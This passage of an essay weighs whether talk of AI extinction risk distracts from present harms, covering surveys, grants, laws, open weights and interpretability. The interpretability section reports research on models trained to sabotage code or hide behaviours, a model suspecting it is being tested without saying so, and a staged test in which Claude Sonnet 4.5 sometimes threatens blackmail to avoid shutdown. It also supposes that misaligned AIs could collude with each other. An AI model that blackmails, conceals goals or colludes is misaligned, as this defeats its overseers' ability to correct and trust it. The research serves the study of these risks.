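Alexander was mostly thinking of the last row. He expected that if the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on existential risks, stopped funding work on AI, it would spend the money on preventing pandemics or nuclear war. He suggested that Acemoglu would do better to take money from people who already cared about unemployment, perhaps by writing that they should worry less about workers who lose their jobs through disability and more about those who lose them to AI. Nobody writes that article, because it would mean attacking a cause that readers respect. Alexander thought commentators attacked work on superintelligence because it sounded silly enough that they could do so without consequence.

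He was probably right about those donors in 2021. But his argument doesn't cover governments, which now also spend money on the long-term risk and could spend it on something else.

### What frightening headlines do to public concern

The best evidence on public opinion is experimental. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

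In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In the third, they gave all three ratings. If the distraction argument is right about individuals, people who had just read about extinction should have given lower ratings to bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

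In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines did not reduce concern about immediate harms. They made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised the rating for immediate harms, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although only the 0.18-point increase was statistically reliable. Whatever people had read, they thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

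One result went the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, we would expect three or four to pass the usual 5% test by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). They therefore applied a stricter standard, which the drop narrowly missed, with an adjusted P-value of 0.051. When they asked again in the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, indistinguishable from no change. The drop was probably a fluke, but the experiments don't rule out a small effect.

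The LessWrong post calls the study "rather definitive" and says it shows that extinction headlines clearly increase concern about immediate risks. That overstates the result, since the increase was reliable only once. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

The design also makes distraction hard to detect. Participants could rate every risk highly without having to choose between them. Someone might rate both extinction and bias at 8 out of 10 but, if given $100 to donate, spend it all on preventing extinction. Participants also answered straight after reading five headlines, whereas the distraction argument is about years of news coverage. And they rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which suggests that many of them weren't thinking about how many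 people each would affect.

Some evidence also suggests that the risk of extinction doesn't hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for communications and policy groups, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people are reluctant to think about death and see no connection to their own lives. Concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, a campaigner who wants governments to control superintelligence might do well to talk about jobs first. The two concerns would then be complements, because concern about jobs would help build support for controls on superintelligence. But a voter who is angry about lost jobs may want retraining and have no interest in those controls. The LessWrong commenters also noted that Hoes and Gilardi hadn't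 tested whether present concerns reduce concern about extinction.

### Searches, followers and grants

Public concern about one risk can stay the same while money and political effort move to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still describes the question as contested and the effects on funding and regulation as unsettled. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

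At the end of 2023, a specialist in AI governance looked at what had happened since that spring, when an open letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction had put existential risk in the news. The specialist sympathised more with people who worry about extinction than with their critics, but published some figures that support the claim that attention to one risk is taken from the other and some that count against it.

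The search data are the most detailed. A statistical model estimated how Google searches for 14 topics and people connected with present harms changed when searches about existential risk rose, after allowing for general interest in AI. For ten of the 14, the effect could have been zero. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, and for the Algorithmic Justice League rose, while searches for "AI ethics" and "copyright" fell. These effects were modest. The fall for copyright was 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the middle week in a ranking of 100 and the 38th lowest. The model also assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. A lawsuit by novelists against an AI company might raise searches for copyright in a week when nobody was talking about extinction.

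Critics of the extinction debate also gained Twitter followers faster than before, and three of them, including Bender and Narayanan, had sudden jumps. This is weak evidence that their causes did well, because a public quarrel attracts followers to both sides.

The grants are more informative, since money spent on one thing can't be spent on another. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the spring's publicity, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

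So the publicity didn't cause an immediate collapse in funding. But the evidence is only a few grants from one foundation and a promise without a timetable, and foundations can take many months to change their priorities. Rising totals can also hide a change in shares. Suppose donors give $10 million to AI causes one year and $20 million the next, and the part for present harms rises from $6 million to $9 million. Work on present harms has 50% more money, but its share has fallen from 60% to 45%. Whether it lost money to other causes depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with the extra $10 million. That's hard to tell, because ChatGPT had made almost everything about AI more prominent.

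The political evidence is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. A few days later, the British government held a summit on AI safety at which three of the four discussions of risk related to existential risk and the fourth to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that countries could deal with bias at home or through existing international talks, whereas catastrophic risks needed a summit. That is a fair reason for the focus of one meeting, but it would be a poor excuse if organisers used it for every meeting.

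### Whether talk of extinction serves the companies

Some critics have a more specific complaint, which doesn't depend on a fixed supply of attention. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. Together, these effects are supposed to draw attention away from present harms.

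Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of talk about extinction happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would make present harms worse. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the alarm. Executives have also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, even though they usually played down the danger there. The same objection applies to Acemoglu's 2024 claim that talk of superintelligence attracts investors and gives executives a free pass. He may be right, but to show it, someone would have to separate the effect of the talk from that of a product hundreds of millions of people were using.

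Swoboda and colleagues have weaker evidence about politicians. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. This shows that the governor wasn't distracted, but the legislature may have been, since its members had spent months on the bill he vetoed. The following year is a better example for the paper's argument, because Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risks and, two weeks later, one on chatbots that act as companions.

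Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction may occur. Their paper adds little independent evidence because it relies heavily on the 2023 figures for searches and grants. One of them also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a pause. Their conclusion may still be right, but a sceptic would want the same finding from someone with less at stake.

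Narayanan has long argued that present harms deserve more attention than speculative ones, but the LessWrong post quotes him as admitting that he was "wrong about the distraction argument". He thinks distraction has happened neither in individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, nor in the coalitions that influence policy. His main example is Biden's executive order, where people worried about safety and people worried about ethics benefited from each other's efforts even though they didn't want to work together. Both groups lost when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

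### Public money and access to lawmakers

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, made the best recent case that attention to one risk is taken from the other. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that work on present risks and work on future risks could in theory help each other. They think this stops being true when people compare the two by *expected value*, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability.

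Suppose one policy would certainly help 10 million people, and another has a one in a million chance of preventing an extinction that would eliminate 100 trillion future lives. The second has an expected value of 100 million lives, so it would rank higher even if the first helped five times as many people. Anyone who strictly ranks policies by expected value will always put extinction first, however well the work on present problems is going. Loi and colleagues conclude that one framework "is designed to override the other".

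This describes the calculation well, but few institutions apply it so strictly. Open Philanthropy, the funder Loi and colleagues criticize most, also spends large sums on malaria and farm animals. Loi and colleagues report that it has put $336 million into AI safety research, but they don't show that any of that money would otherwise have gone to campaigns against bias. Alexander's reply about private donors still holds here.

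It doesn't work for their other examples, which involve public money and access to power. Britain's Alignment Project, which is partly government-funded, studies how to keep future systems under control, and a government could spend that money on almost anything. Loi and colleagues also describe a fellowship, paid for by Open Philanthropy, that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. In 2023, Heinrich was one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI through a series of nine forums. An adviser in that position can influence which subjects senators hear about. But only one of the forums was mainly about doomsday scenarios. Others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, so any attempt by the adviser to push present harms aside had little success.

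The clearest case of displacement came in February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. With limited staff, the institute had to choose, and it dropped a well-documented present harm. But bias gave way to other present harms as well as to extinction risk, since the new priorities included fraud and child abuse images. Ministers also had political reasons for dropping bias just after Trump's return to office. Persuading people not to worry about superintelligence would therefore have done little to get the institute to study bias.

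### Whether the quarrel is about loyalty

The evidence for distraction is weak, yet intelligent people keep making the argument. One writer who worries about extinction has suggested that they are really competing for status. On this view, supporting action against extinction means admitting that people like Yudkowsky were right and critics like Gebru were wrong. Yudkowsky's side would then have more influence over every other question about AI, including the ones Gebru cares about most.

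This would explain why police brutality and faked evidence don't compete for attention. The same campaigners usually raise both, so a success for one cause helps the other. By contrast, an American on the left might call the war on drug cartels a distraction from treating addiction, because the people who favour the two policies disagree about nearly everything else. Climate change is more like the police case, since most people who worry about this summer's heatwaves also worry about famine in 2100. That may be why Alexander's famine parallel sounds odd.

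Critics of the extinction debate can find it irritating without being jealous. Suppose you have spent years exposing police corruption, and the newspapers fill up with claims that demons are possessing police officers. You would probably call the demons a distraction, meaning that they don't exist. You might use the public's new interest in the police to talk about corruption, but if you joined forces with the demon-hunters, you would look foolish when no demons appeared. Many critics see superintelligence in roughly this way. They are hostile because they think the risk isn't real, so the useful thing to discuss with them is whether it is.

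Both explanations are probably true of some people, but neither shows whether attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms. They suggest that the two concerns will compete less if the same people raise both, as Acemoglu himself has begun to do.

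## See which research and rules serve both risks and which force a choice

Near-term harm and long-term risk would also compete less if the same work reduced both. One candidate is *interpretability*, methods for finding out how a model reaches its output. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander recommended it for both parole algorithms and future AGI, and called controlling weak AI systems a "trial run" for controlling stronger ones.

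Interpretability research would help with parole decisions less than this example suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, including criminal risk scores. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they report that most of these use decades-old statistics simple enough to interpret. If a company refuses to publish its formula, a court order would help a prisoner more than interpretability research would. The research becomes necessary when a language model makes the decision, because nobody can work out the model's reasons by reading the billions of numbers inside it.

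### From biased hiring to hidden goals

Companies already use language models to screen job applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. In a simple test, telling the models not to discriminate was enough to prevent bias. But when they added realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning always gave neutral-sounding justifications, so it didn't reveal the bias.

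Karvonen and Marks fixed the problem inside the model. While a language model reads a CV, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. The method, slightly simplified, is:

1. Run the model on examples from two groups and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction along which the model separates the groups.
3. For each new CV, move the activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, and leave everything else alone.

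If one group averages 2 along this direction and the other averages 6, every CV ends up at 4. The bias typically fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, although Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using a separate set of made-up examples. The models lost little of their general ability.

Anthropic uses a related idea to look for hidden goals. For each word, its researchers find the pattern of internal activity that makes a model more likely to use that word later (*A global workspace in language models*, 2026). They can then list words whose patterns are active but that don't appear in the model's answer. They tried this on a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code. Even when the request was ordinary and the answer looked fine, the list included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". An unmodified model's list contained no such words.

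So the same basic method applies to both risks. Researchers can find the pattern for a concept and change it, whether the concept is race or fraud. Some researchers also work on both risks. Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the hiring paper, also works at Anthropic on finding hidden goals.

Both cases also show why tests need to be realistic. The hiring models looked fair until the test resembled a real job. In one of Anthropic's staged tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and finds out that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive, but its list contained "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers switched those patterns off, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Switching them off may have disturbed the model in other ways, but the original result is still much less reassuring.

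A tool for finding hidden goals can also help with everyday faults. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe activations in English and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The researchers used the descriptions to detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. An early version of the same model had answered some English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

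### When a failure is rare, hidden or irreversible

Hiring bias is fairly easy to measure because researchers know that two equally good CVs should do equally well. They have no such check for hidden goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare their descriptions with what a model really believes, because nobody can observe that. They could only confirm that signs of suspicion were more common in tests than in real conversations, and less common when they made a test more realistic. The descriptions also include invented details, such as the name of a king whom the text never mentions. An investigator can treat a description as a lead and check it, but it would be rash to treat one without warning signs as proof that a model is safe.

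Researchers can get round this by planting the secret themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator tried to identify each model's behaviour. Interpretability tools helped it with the easier models but not with those given tougher training in concealment, where some of the tools made it perform worse. A method that fails when researchers merely change how they train the same model could easily fail on a system that became deceptive by itself.

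Rare failures are hard to find by testing, even when nothing is hidden. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations. Testers would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once (the chance of missing it is 0.99999^300,000 ≈ 0.05). With 1,000 conversations, their chance of seeing it is about 1%. By contrast, they would need only a few hundred pairs of CVs to detect a 12% gap in interview rates.

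People also learn by correcting mistakes. A company that discovers a bias in its hiring model can change the model and reconsider the applicants it rejected. But the AI Futures Project wants to be ready for a world in which people get "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk. It also doubts that safeguards against weak systems will stop strong ones, just as a good password keeps out ordinary criminals but not Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. It still considers control methods invaluable while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find better ones. That is a good reason to develop them on present systems, while people can still recover from most mistakes.

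### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Alexander's example of cooperation was the 2017 Asilomar conference, where leading researchers from both camps wrote a joint agenda. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that dividing the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, and that the connections between the two deserved more attention.

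In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a less demanding approach, borrowing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that during the preparation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, people with violently opposed ideologies agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why. For AI, candidates for such agreement include audits of algorithms and bans on military uses.

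People worried about short-term risks and people worried about long-term risks can support the same rule for different reasons, until its details depend on those reasons. Suppose both camps support a law that pays for 100 days of auditing per model. One camp wants auditors to spend those days looking for bias, and the other wants them to look for hidden goals. Once the law passes, the camps have to argue about how to divide the days.

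Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest assessing a risk separately from the politics of talking about it. For example, even if a critic is right that talk of extinction helps companies avoid regulation, that isn't evidence of how likely extinction is. Sætra and Danaher would place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. Their tentative version puts runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. People can then decide whether to tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

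They compare this to a chemical company with high carbon emissions. One executive worries about spills, while another worries that the whole business will become unviable. A sensible company plans for both. However, a chief executive can settle disputes between the two, and nobody has that role in the dispute over AI.

The grid also can't settle where to put runaway AI. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, call disagreement about its likelihood arguably one of the root differences between the camps. People who work on alignment mostly expect someone will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, whereas people who work on AI ethics consider the chance of this negligible in the foreseeable future. Sætra and Danaher concede that some critics would refuse to fill in the grid because they see choosing which risks to measure as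 political. For everyone else, the grid would at least show which disagreements are about likelihood and which are about what to do.

### What the laws cover

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk uses and for the most capable general models. California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks that took effect in January 2026, has no equivalent category for high-risk uses.

| Rule | What brings a system under it | Main duties |
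|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses | What people use it for, such as hiring, credit or policing | Manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow human oversight |
| AI Act, most capable general models | Normally, training that takes more than 10²⁵ calculations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Training that takes more than 10²⁶ calculations | Report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers; the largest companies must also publish a safety plan |

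A small model that decides who gets a loan falls under the first row only, while a giant chatbot falls under the second even if nobody uses it for lending. If the chatbot's training took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, it is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Europe's duties for general models have applied since August 2025, earlier than most of its duties for high-risk uses.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage. That leaves out biased hiring and, at least until the final shock, the accumulative catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes.

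In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to labelling whole fields as high-risk, because an insurer might use AI for something fairly harmless, such as reading scanned forms, or for something riskier, such as deciding claims. The final version of the AI Act partly addresses this objection by exempting narrow procedural tasks. Its duties for general models also fill some of the gaps that Sætra and Danaher saw in the draft, although some of those duties depend on how much computing was used to train the model, which is a crude measure of danger.

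### The conflict over open weights

Separate duties can coexist, but some policies reduce one risk but increase the other. If a company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, study it and remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the weights back.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two strategies. *Nonproliferation* means keeping powerful AI in few hands, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on open weights. *Resilience* means making society better able to deal with harm, wherever it comes from. Their argument against nonproliferation goes roughly as follows:

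1. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost is falling.
2. Governments would therefore need harsher and harsher controls, which criminals could ignore.
3. A few companies would gain power, and a flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it, as worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.
4. If a model leaked anyway, society would have neglected its other defences.
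5. Governments should therefore reject nonproliferation and invest in resilience.

They accept that one part of resilience, which includes promoting open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and that tools for finding security flaws have been free for years and defenders have used them well. They recommend defending against engineered diseases with measures such as screening synthetic biology orders, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

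The AI Futures Project replies that it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies alone. It would start with rules for companies and treaties between countries, because it expects companies to reach dangerous abilities long before open developers do. These measures would limit the companies' power as well as the danger of misalignment. It also doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to a shock. For instance, a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. And if the attackers' AI and the defenders' AI are both misaligned, it sees no defence, because the systems could make a deal with each other.

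This last point is the strongest objection to relying on resilience. A hospital can defend itself against a human hacker by running more copies of a good security tool, but that doesn't help if the system being copied is deceptive. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have human hackers in mind.

If open models catch up with closed ones in six months, a rule that only slows the release of closed models delays the danger by six months. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a delay can be useful. Hospitals and power companies could use the new model in those months to find and fix their own security flaws.

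Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. This claim is too strong, because training the largest models takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so chip controls become much less effective once a company publishes the model's weights.

The conflict over open models only partly divides people who worry about present harms from people who worry about extinction. Criminals have used open image models to make sexual images of children, which is a present harm. But Karvonen and Marks needed open models for their work on bias, and an employer that rents a closed model can't apply their hiring fix itself. Sheshadri and colleagues also used open models to study hidden behaviour.

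It makes more sense to judge each release by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already do. A model slightly weaker than existing open ones adds little, while one much better at designing viruses could add a lot. When developers can't tell how much risk a model adds, waiting is usually safer, because they can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once they're out. While they wait, though, companies with closed models gain power that may be hard to take away.

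### Measures both sides support

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with Kokotajlo, Lifland and other people who expect much faster progress. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree on these measures:

- Developers of the most advanced AI have to disclose their safety measures and explain why they think their systems are safe.
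- Independent auditors test models during and after training.
- The law gives whistleblowers stronger protection, and independent safety researchers a safe harbour.
- Governments hire people who understand AI well enough to follow the industry.
- Funders pay for research on alignment, including interpretability, and on controls that would work even if alignment failed.
- Nobody gives current AI systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or other critical systems.
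- Governments watch for companies that use AI to improve AI rapidly in secret.

This resembles the agreement Stix and Maas wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage AI even if alignment stays imperfect, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expect those controls to fail against superhuman systems. Both sides can still want the same audit. But agreement hasn't been enough to get the measures adopted. In their 2026 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government on transparency, auditing or safe harbours.

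### Climate policy as a model

Climate policy offers a model for institutions that deal with present and future harm together. The IPCC reports on this decade's heatwaves as well as ice sheets that may take centuries to melt, and it informs governments without telling them what to do. The 40-member scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025 is a partial counterpart. Under the Paris Agreement, countries also report regularly on their emissions and plans. What Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience is similar to what climate policy calls adaptation.

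Bristow and colleagues argue that division and politicisation can undermine the response to a shared danger, as they did with climate change and COVID. They worry about *ideological sorting*, in which people's opinions on separate questions come to match their group's. For example, a campaigner against biased policing software might feel obliged to dismiss the risk from superintelligence. Bristow and colleagues think opposing groups understand each other better with the help of "surprising validators", people who support a claim that others wouldn't expect them to support. Acemoglu has become one by saying that preventing rogue superintelligence is urgent.

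However, AI moves too fast for a copy of the IPCC to keep up. The panel's latest full assessment took about eight years, and eight years before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had just released its first GPT model. Much of the evidence about advanced AI is also inside companies, whereas outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from fuel use and satellite data.

A more basic difference is that warming depends on everyone's total emissions, so if nine countries cut theirs and a tenth doesn't, the nine have still reduced the damage. Partial efforts also reduce many present AI harms, since each court that drops a biased algorithm helps its own defendants. But if nine developers are careful and a tenth loses control of a superintelligence, the care of the nine may not prevent the harm. An agreement to prevent that would have to cover every developer capable of building a superintelligence.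 It would resemble nuclear inspection more than the Paris Agreement, where countries choose their own targets. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear inspection has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.
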